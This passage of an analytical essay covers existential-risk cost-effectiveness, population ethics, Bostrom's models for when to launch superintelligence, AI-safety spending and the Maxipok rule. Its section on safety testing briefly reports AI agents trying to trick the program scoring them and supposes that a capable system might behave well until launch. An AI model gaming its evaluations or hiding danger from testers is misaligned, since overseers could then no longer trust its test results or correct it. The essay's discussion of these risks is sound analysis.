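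Surviving the transition would not be enough by itself. In the earlier illustration based on Ord's figures, the risk from sources other than AI is about 7.4% a century. If the AI risk disappeared after the transition but the other risks continued, survival would be worth about 13.5 centuries, and lowering this century's risk by two percentage points would gain only 0.27 centuries. For the gain to be 20 centuries, superintelligence would also have to reduce almost every other risk permanently. A system that powerful could also make a tyranny permanent, as a world government could.

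But the possibility of a time of perils can matter even if we aren't confident in it. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but describes this as only a subjective judgement. If the reduction in risk has a 10% chance of gaining 20 centuries and a 90% chance of gaining a tenth of a century, its expected value is about 2.1 centuries, more than nine-tenths of which comes from the less likely outcome.

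Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Thorstad's simple model is a good objection to people who are sure that risk will stay high, but a much weaker one to people who are unsure.

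### Cumulative risk, background risk and population

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad argues that Bostrom confuses the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk that people can now affect. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years, or 10 million centuries, humanity would need an average risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists, who think today's decisions should give great weight to the long-term future, put this century's risk at 15–20%. An apparently tiny improvement in the chance of surviving a billion years therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century, and later generations would have to achieve most of that fall.

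Defenders can reply that we don't need to lower the later risk ourselves if it will be low anyway. Suppose that humanity, if it survives this century, has a 1% chance of lasting the full billion years. Removing 10⁻⁸ of this century's risk then saves at least a million lives on average, instead of 100 million. Thorstad is right that Bostrom's figure is too high unless a long future is nearly certain after this century, but a million lives is still a lot for such a small reduction in risk.

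He also points out that preventing one disaster does not prevent the others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which ignores the chance that AI or something else kills them first. The table shows the cost per year of life using one of their three estimates of biological risk, a range of 0.005% to 0.014% a century.

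| Calculation | Total existential risk 20% a century | Total existential risk 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, ignoring other risks | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Including other risks, if the programme works in every century | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Including other risks, if it works only in this century | $36,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

A time of perils would reverse much of this. If total risk fell to 0.1% after this century, the programme would cost roughly $180–500 per year of life even if it worked only in this century, which is still worse than the $100 benchmark for global health. But the size of the biological risk matters at least as much as whether there is a time of perils. If we use Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics and treat it as the risk of extinction, a year of life costs about $150 without a time of perils and less than $1 with one.

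Thorstad's remaining complaint is that Bostrom counts the people Earth could support, rather than the number demographers think are likely to be born. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live. Preventing one percentage point of extinction risk would then save up to 300 million future lives, plus those of people now alive. High-fertility groups could eventually reverse the decline, but Thorstad notes that their birth rates are falling too. Easily copied digital minds could make the projection irrelevant. The projection is therefore a good reason to doubt that 10¹⁶ is conservative, but not to treat 30 billion as a maximum.

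### Whether creating people does any good

These calculations mostly count people who do not exist yet. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war prevents all later generations from existing. If creating people has no value, the larger war is worse only because it kills the remaining 80 million of 8 billion people, and the difference between the wars is far smaller than he thought.

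Many people find it natural to be neutral about creating happy people. A couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy have not wronged anyone. But nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony. If a terrible life counts against creating someone, a defender of neutrality has to explain why a wonderful life does not count in favour.

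The philosopher John Broome raised another problem. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If having the child is exactly as good as having no child in both cases, then the two lives must be equally good, but one is better than the other. A defender can avoid this contradiction by saying that having the child and having no child can't be ranked against each other, instead of saying they are equally good. But that makes it hard to say how much extinction matters compared with anything else.

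Person-affecting views also have trouble explaining why it is wrong to harm distant generations. A major policy changes which couples meet and when they conceive, so after a few generations nearly everyone born is a different person from those who would have been born without it. If people in 2300 have hard lives because of our choices but would not otherwise have existed, we have not made any of them worse off. Most people still think it would be wrong to leave them a ruined planet.

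Adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with lives worth 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. A trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 2 each, have twice as much, so their world counts as better. Valuing average welfare instead avoids this, but it also removes most of the astronomical value of reducing existential risk. If 100 billion past lives were worth 10 each, another 100 billion lives worth 20 would raise the average to 15, while 10¹⁶ such lives would raise it only to just under 20.

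On some ethical views, extinction is bad for reasons other than the loss of new lives. Baum and colleagues describe one that values humanity's survival and flourishing but not the size of its population. The philosopher Robert Adams thinks we owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project that includes science, art and the search for a more just society. These are real reasons to prevent extinction, but they don't get stronger as the number of possible people increases, so they can't support Bostrom's comparisons.

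Someone unsure which view is right might give the impersonal view a weight of only 1%. That view would still dominate her decision if 10¹⁶ lives were at stake, but it might not if the number were 30 billion. People disagree about whether a view she thinks is probably false should have so much influence.

### Discounting and doubt about the distant future

Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones. If a person discounts welfare by 1% a year just because it comes later, an endless future of constant welfare is worth only 100 present years, and lowering extinction risk by two percentage points is worth at most two of those years. Most philosophers who write about this reject such discounting, because suffering is no less bad when it happens later. Discounting for the chance that nobody will be alive is easier to defend, but an analyst whose model already includes extinction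 risk would be counting it twice.

Another worry is that the effects of our actions may not last. Christian Tarsney, whose model Thorstad describes, compares two ways to spend $1 million. One reliably provides 10,000 years of healthy life, while the other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. In the model, people then settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light until some event ends the benefit. The long-term option has the higher expected value only if the chance of such an event is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad argues that settlers would stay at each star for about a thousand years before moving on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

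Neither threshold rules out the long-term option for someone unsure of the rate, because very low possible rates contribute most of the value. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* prefers Tarsney's approach for this reason. But that approach does not address doubts about whether the future will be good. Kruus calculates that if we have no idea whether the future will be good or bad, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than some global health charities.

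### The case for present people alone

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each person alive. He thought that, for someone who counts only existing people, this harm was in the same broad range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. The loss would be far greater if medicine or brain preservation could otherwise let some existing people live for thousands of years.

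Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that governments should spend much more on prevention even if they ignore future generations. They apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. American agencies commonly use a figure above $10 million for each death a measure is expected to prevent. At $10 million, for example, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that all 340 million Americans die would save 340,000 lives on average, so the government should be willing to pay up to $3.4 trillion for it. Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because voters could accept it, whereas Bostrom's reasoning could require extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

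Whether a programme passes this test depends heavily on the risk estimate. If extinction would take 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people, the $250 billion biosecurity programme costs about $2,300 per year of life using Ord's estimate of one in 30. That is well below the tens of thousands of dollars that many governments will pay. Using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% for extinction by engineered pathogens, it costs about $780,000. But they also gave a 0.8% chance to a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If the programme cuts that risk by 1% too, the cost falls to about $100,000 or less, depending on how many people the pandemic would kill. For present people, preventing disasters that humanity would survive can therefore matter more than preventing extinction.

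The test is harder for a charity donor, who can save a year of life for about $100. If the woman of 70 leaves $10,000 to a malaria charity, it could save 100 years of life. To do as much good with the same money, the prevention fund would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 3 billion if only present people count. If future people count too and risk stays at 20% a century, one in 40 billion is enough. If the time of perils ends after this century and risk then falls to 0.1% a century, one in 8 trillion is enough. No one can measure a change that small, so she would have to judge the fund by the work it pays for and how that work might prevent a disaster.

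## Deciding how long to wait before building superintelligence

Waiting to build superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs the added safety against those deaths, counting only people now alive, and usually favours a wait of a few years or less. If future generations count as well, a similar calculation can favour a wait of decades.

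### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's first model, humanity either launches superintelligence today, meaning that it puts the system into general use, or never does. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Average life expectancy at that rate is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching lengthens expected life when

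(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if *x* is below about 97%.

The general version allows life to get better as well as longer. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after, launching now is better than never launching when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The table gives the highest acceptable risk for two life expectancies.

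| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% limit on acceptable risk therefore depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives without making them better, the limit falls to about 33%.

The 97% limit also holds only if failure is no worse than death. Several people in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper objected that a failed or misused superintelligence could leave people in inescapable servitude. If failure brought 1,400 years as bad as the successful ones are good, the limit would fall to about 49%. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than the formula gives.

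### Waiting for a safer system

In the second model, humanity chooses when to launch superintelligence. The risk of a failed launch falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. Meanwhile, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, so they have an average of 40 years left to live.

Suppose launching superintelligence now has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and each year of research reduces that risk by a tenth. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also means losing 2% of the population who would otherwise have lived. If the risk is 50%, a year's research lowers it by five points and the loss is only about 1.25%, so waiting is clearly better. Launching immediately is better if the risk is 5%, because a year's research lowers it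 by only half a point and the loss is more than 2%.

Bostrom's formula for the best date can be rearranged to give the risk at which to stop waiting:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *r* is the continuous rate at which risk falls, or −ln(1 − *g*) if risk falls by a fraction *g* each year. If risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, people should wait until it reaches 3%, because that will happen soon. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because most of them would be dead before it fell much further. The longest waits therefore occur when initial risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful.

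Later versions of the model add three refinements. The table shows the best wait as each one is added to those before it.

| Initial risk and its yearly fall | Years of life only | 3% discounting | Life afterwards twice as good | Extra years worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
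| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 95%, falling 1% a year | 31 years | 93 years | 44 years | 46 years |

A commenter on Bostrom's paper noticed that it lists the first wait in the bottom row as 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4.

Discounting at 3% a year greatly reduces the value of success. The 1,400 years of life that people could expect after success are worth only about 33 present years, while the 40 years they expect without superintelligence are worth about 18. Success then multiplies the value of life by less than two instead of by 35, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%.

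If life after a launch is twice as good, discounting also makes people impatient to reach it, so the waits shorten again. The last refinement accounts for risk aversion, since few people would bet their life on a coin toss to double their remaining years. With the level of risk aversion Bostrom takes from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. This lengthens most waits a little, but launching at the model's best time can still be very dangerous. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a launch at that time has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

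Bostrom agrees with the complaint that his figure of 1,400 years is somewhat arbitrary, but the number matters less than it seems to. With 3% discounting, even an infinite life is worth only 33.3 present years, hardly more than a life of 1,400 years is worth.

The constant death rate is a more serious weakness. At 2.5% a year, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The actual rate is lower because most people now alive are young and most of their deaths are decades away. The model gets the average remaining life about right but puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years, which exaggerates the loss of life from a short wait. If we put 0.8% into the same formula, the best wait in the top row grows from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer is somewhat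 lower, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still years rather than months.

### Why the pause should come late

Researchers can learn more about the safety of a system once it has been built, so Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause between building it and launching it. He expects safety to improve quickly at the start of that pause, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work, and then more slowly as they run out of easy problems. The table shows one of his schedules, starting from a risk of 20%.

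| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests of the finished system | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Further fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Basic research | No limit | 2% | 6.6% after ten more years |

In Bostrom's model, nearly half of the risk disappears in the first 1.3 years, and the next five years remove only another 2.4 percentage points. If the system were ready today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the model's assumed stages does. A pause is most useful while safety is improving fastest, but these particular lengths come from a schedule that Bostrom made up for illustration, since nobody has a finished superintelligence to study.

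Bostrom also asks what a planner would do if she could speed through the years before the pause. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to hurry through those years and then pause. Suppose they would normally last ten years, during which risk falls by 5% a year from 20%. If she can't shorten them, the best launch comes after 10.3 years, at a risk of 8.3%. If she can skip them, it comes after 1.3 years, all spent pausing, at a risk of 10.5%. She accepts about two extra percentage points of risk to launch nine years sooner.

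The advice assumes that hurrying does no damage itself. If a race to build the system left researchers with worse tools for understanding it, or left governments unprepared, the burst of progress during the pause might be smaller. The advice also assumes that someone will be able to pause. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a pause of 1.3 years would need agreement from its competitors or an order from governments. He prefers a pause that lasts only as long as the leader's advantage, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Wider moratoriums could last longer, but he lists many ways they could backfire, such as by moving the work to less careful countries.

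### Letting tests decide

A fixed date makes sense only if the planner knows the risk. In a further model, Bostrom assumes that the planner initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Each time safety research cuts the risk by another fifth, the planner runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

Her average estimate of the risk starts at 50%. If we ignore the fall in risk between tests, one pass lowers it to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. She should therefore launch early after a run of passes and keep working after a run of failures. If the system were ready now and followed the schedule above, the average wait would be 1.4 years when the true initial risk is 1%, and 8.9 years when it is 99%.

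Tests can make the planner more or less cautious. With that schedule, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety research in the third stage is twice as fast, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the planner stops waiting in the cases that look safe.

Testing only works if dangerous systems don't hide the danger. The agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to trick the program that scored them, and a more capable system might behave well until launch. A pass would then be much weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model, and could even be misleading. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

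### Who gains from speed

The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch because they are the least likely to survive a wait. The next table applies Bostrom's simplest timing formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming risk falls by 10% a year.

| Years the person can expect to live | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
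|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 15 | 38% | None | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 65% | None | None |

The woman of 70, with perhaps 15 years left, would launch immediately at a 20% risk if she cared only about her own lifespan. Her granddaughter would want to wait. The formula understates their disagreement because it assumes the young woman's death rate is constant. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that everyone would have after a successful launch, so waiting a year would barely reduce her expected lifespan. To maximize her lifespan, she should accept only a very low risk, at least until she begins to age. People whose lives are miserable now also have less to lose from a failed launch, whatever their age.

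Many theories of social policy give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this usually favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The best wait becomes much longer if the worst-off are those who have not yet had a full life. If 70 years is enough and further years add little, the old have little to gain from longer life, while the young could lose the years they are owed. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age seems dispensable mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.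 The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how they would value living for centuries more.

An old man may want to delay superintelligence for the sake of his grandchildren, and a young woman may want to hurry it for the sake of her parents. Bostrom thinks these family concerns roughly cancel out.

All of this assumes that everyone gets the treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the first model would fall from 97% to 77%. The other nine in ten would face that risk and gain nothing. The argument that moving quickly would help the poor therefore depends on how the benefits are shared, which Bostrom leaves out of his paper.

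### If ordinary medicine gets much better

Waiting to build superintelligence carries a high risk of death because people age, so a treatment for ageing would lower that risk. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, because people would face the present death rate for five years and a tenth of it for the other 45.

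Two of his tables show what happens if the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as someone can build superintelligence. The table below compares some of the best pauses in that case with those under ordinary mortality.

| When the system could be ready, and risk today | Ordinary mortality, 3% discounting | Mortality falls, 3% discounting | Mortality falls, 1.5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
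| Now, 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| Now, 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 34 years |
| In ten years, 50% | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 6.3 years |
| In ten years, 80% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 10.7 years |

The pauses get longer, though some hardly change at 3% discounting. In this case launching no longer helps anyone live longer, so the only reason left to launch is that life afterwards is better. People who discount the future at 3% are still in a hurry for that better life, while those who discount it at 1.5% are more willing to wait, which partly explains the difference between the last two columns. Conversely, if early AI systems made the world so dangerous that the death rate doubled, the pause in the first row would shorten to about seven months.

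A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper complained that he never says how likely life extension is without superintelligence. He models safety research in great detail, but in his main tables this probability is in effect zero. This is a fair complaint. In the first model, a 10% chance that ordinary medicine will give people now alive 1,400 years raises their remaining life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 years to 176, and lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 87%. A 50% chance lowers it to 49%.

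Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts this possibility as another reason to pause late rather than early. He gave no number. He also accepted that better brain preservation would make the best waiting time longer. He thinks that if people could be made safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

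### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, the people who die during a wait are a small part of what is at stake. Bostrom's earlier *Astronomical Waste* calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of millions of years. But a delay is useful only while it lowers total risk, and ambient risk from other sources limits how long it can do so.

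*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* chooses the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. In its example, the risk from launching (transition risk) falls by 10% of its current level each year, while each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk from other causes (ambient risk). Once transition risk is down to about 1%, another year of research lowers it by about 0.1 percentage points, which only offsets the risk added by waiting. If transition risk starts at 20%, reaching that point takes about 30 years, and humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is about 96%. Launching when transition risk is 19%, the best point in Bostrom's simplest timing model, gives a chance of only about 81%.

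At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.9 billion people would die in those 30 years. The best wait doesn't depend much on safety progress being steady. With the schedule in which progress slows to 2% a year, it is about 33 years from a 20% risk. It depends more on ambient risk. If that were 1% a year, it would be best to launch once the risk had fallen to about 9%, after only eight years of steady 10% progress.

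Even a mild concern for future people makes the wait much longer. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper supposed that people now alive would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. So the waits in the simple models are short because those models give future people no weight, not because the interests of present and future people conflict much.

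### What safety is worth in money

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a planner should run AI that makes people richer but carries the same risk of human extinction in every year of use. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. A planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because a 1% risk of losing it then cancels out 10% growth. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, this takes 40 years. People are then 55 times as rich, but the chance of extinction by that point is 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, with relative risk aversion of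 2 instead of 1, the planner stops after about four and a half years, and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

Unlike extra wealth, longer life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. When Jones lets AI reduce mortality in his model, the planner tolerates far more risk. His model and Bostrom's therefore both imply that wealth alone is a poor reason to risk everyone's life, and that a cure for ageing is a much better one.

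A later paper by Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers spending money to reduce the risk instead of waiting. At the usual American value of about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The right amount is much less certain than the case for spending more, and Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he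 couldn't say exactly what it is.

Money that speeds up safety research also eases the conflict over timing between the old, who gain from an earlier launch, and the young, who gain from a safer one. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, people should wait 9.4 years and launch at a 19% risk. If better-funded research cuts it by 50% a year, they should wait only 3.9 years and launch at a 3% risk. Nobody knows whether money could speed up safety research that much, or how much it would take.

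### Consent and what people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because nobody could opt out of a launch the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. When another critic made a similar point, Bostrom answered that a patient also needs to know the odds before deciding, and that his analysis could inform whoever makes the choice. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who may act on it.

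Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think you were mad. He offers no survey, but his guess is plausible, since few people show much interest in living for centuries. Their concern for humanity's survival is harder to judge. One defender of the paper cited a study in which people, asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But someone with that view could still refuse a one-in-five chance of being killed, along with their children, a few years from now.

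Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of doom can also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. With 8 billion people alive, the 240 million survivors would have a total of 336 billion years of life, against 320 billion for everyone without a launch. Under the first model, the launch is therefore worthwhile, though nearly everyone would call it mass murder. The critic adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the original gamble is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants, while a failed gamble would leave nobody alive.

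Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when building superintelligence would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The model leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years, and he thinks there may be a moral difference between going out to kill people and allowing technology to progress. The falling value of extra years changes the result little, since even if 1,400 years are worth only 14 times as much as 40, the limit is still about 93%. The difference between killing and allowing is also doubtful when a company deliberately launches a system that it thinks may kill everyone. Fairness is the better reply, because a gamble that everyone shares treats people more equally than a plan that sacrifices most of them for the rest. But this explains only why the certain killing is worse in one respect, not how large a shared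 gamble anyone may impose.

If the model's answer is to wait three years, the wait would not restart each year, as a critic might object, because the rule is to launch when risk falls to a certain level, and each year of research brings risk closer to that level. Bostrom does describe a real danger of endless delay, because the people in charge may always be those who are neither old nor sick, and each new group of them would have its own reasons to wait.

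Bostrom says that his paper does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the impersonal view for future work. Häggström calls such statements a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Bostrom replies that philosophers often work out what one view implies before combining it with others, as he did for the impersonal view in his earlier papers. The formal results are clearly conditional on the person-affecting view, but the slogan about harbours and the comparison with surgery are not, and busy policymakers are more likely to remember those than the assumptions behind the tables.

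## Choosing between survival, better outcomes and less suffering

Money and research can go towards making an existential catastrophe less likely, improving the futures in which humanity survives, preventing astronomical suffering, or helping people now alive. These aims often overlap. Keeping AI systems under control, for example, could serve all four. But they compete when a donor has to choose between projects, and a measure that serves one aim sometimes damages another.

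### Bostrom's rule and the all-or-nothing future

Bostrom's Maxipok rule, intended for people who want to do good impartially, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, argues that the rule depends on an assumption called Dichotomy, that nearly all possible futures are either excellent or close to worthless. If a catastrophe is worth about 0 and every other future is worth between 95 and 100, preventing a catastrophe gains about 95 points or more, while improving one of the other futures gains at most 5. If those other futures range evenly from 10 to 100, improving them could matter as much as preventing catastrophe.

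One reason to believe in Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid any argument that might change his mind. Greater wealth wouldn't guarantee convergence either. One person's wish to be the richest can be satisfied, but many people who share that wish can keep competing for resources without limit.

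A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper on the EA Forum, gives a better argument for convergence. People who want to do what is right but are unsure what that is should come to agree more as they share what they know. The argument doesn't apply to people with fixed causes, since someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows could agree on every fact and still spend their money differently.

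Dichotomy could also be true because there is a low limit on how good a future can be, so that almost any decent future comes close to it. Few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests they don't think anything could be a thousand times as good. But a limit on how good futures can be doesn't imply a limit on how bad they can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then range from excellent to unimaginably terrible, and making a terrible one less terrible would be very valuable.

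If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be, survival could even be bad on average. If a utopia in one solar system is already near that limit, using all 10²² or so star systems within reach to produce suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. A one in 10²² chance of that happening would be enough to outweigh all the good futures. The commenter doubts that the future will contain many lives not worth living, because people could choose to end them. But digital minds couldn't make that choice if their owners didn't let them.

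The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of matter and energy might produce over a thousand times as much value as the average of the other worthwhile uses people are likely to choose. A civilisation would then either find the best use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. The evidence for this is limited. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. However, people's sense of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Neither finding is strong evidence about minds designed to be happy, and *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves the question open.

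Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups could divide the universe among themselves. If the groups that choose the best use hold 30% of the stars, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. Raising their share to 31% would be an enormous gain without preventing an existential catastrophe. The commenter objects that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, leaving most surviving futures about equally good. That would be true if the groups chose their values independently, but if they all descend from a few governments or companies on Earth, they may share mistakes, and the average could still vary widely from one future to another.

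Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to *Against Maxipok*, thinks the criticism targets too strong a version of the rule. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best, so its critics need to show that some other usable rule would lead to better decisions. Cotton-Barratt also suggests that most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. Those would be existential catastrophes, so preventing them is already part of following Maxipok. This is a good defence, but it makes the rule much broader than preventing extinction and AI takeover. Someone following it would also have to worry about who owns other star systems and what rights digital minds have.

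### A worked comparison

A simple example comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a near-best future, and every other future is worth 1% as much. With extinction at 0 and a near-best future at 100, the average surviving future is worth

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9

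Bentham's Bulldog assumes that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future. If a near-best future is worth 100, any other future in which humanity survives is worth 1, and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 9.81. Ending the risk of extinction would raise it to 10.9, a gain of 1.09. Adding one percentage point to the chance of a near-best future, given survival, would gain 0.9 × 0.01 × 99, or 0.89. Ending extinction risk therefore does as much good as raising that chance by about 1.2 percentage points, from 10% to 11.2%. Bentham's Bulldog gives 1.9%, but that doesn't follow from his inputs.

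The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Average value of survival | Gain from ending extinction risk | Equivalent rise in the near-best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 1.09 | 1.2 points |
| Extinction risk is 1% | 10.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 points |
| Extinction risk is 50% | 10.9 | 5.45 | 11 points |
| Near-best chance is 1% | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.2 points |
| Near-best chance is 50% | 50.5 | 5.05 | 5.7 points |
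| Other futures are worth 50 | 55 | 5.5 | 12 points |
| Other futures are worth 90 | 91 | 9.1 | No rise is enough |
| Other futures are worth −10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 points |

The value of the other surviving futures matters most. If they are worth 90, ending extinction risk is better than guaranteeing a near-best future. The person-affecting view favours survival because it ranks a common-sense utopia close to the best future. If the other futures are worth less than about −11, survival is bad on average, so ending extinction risk would do harm.

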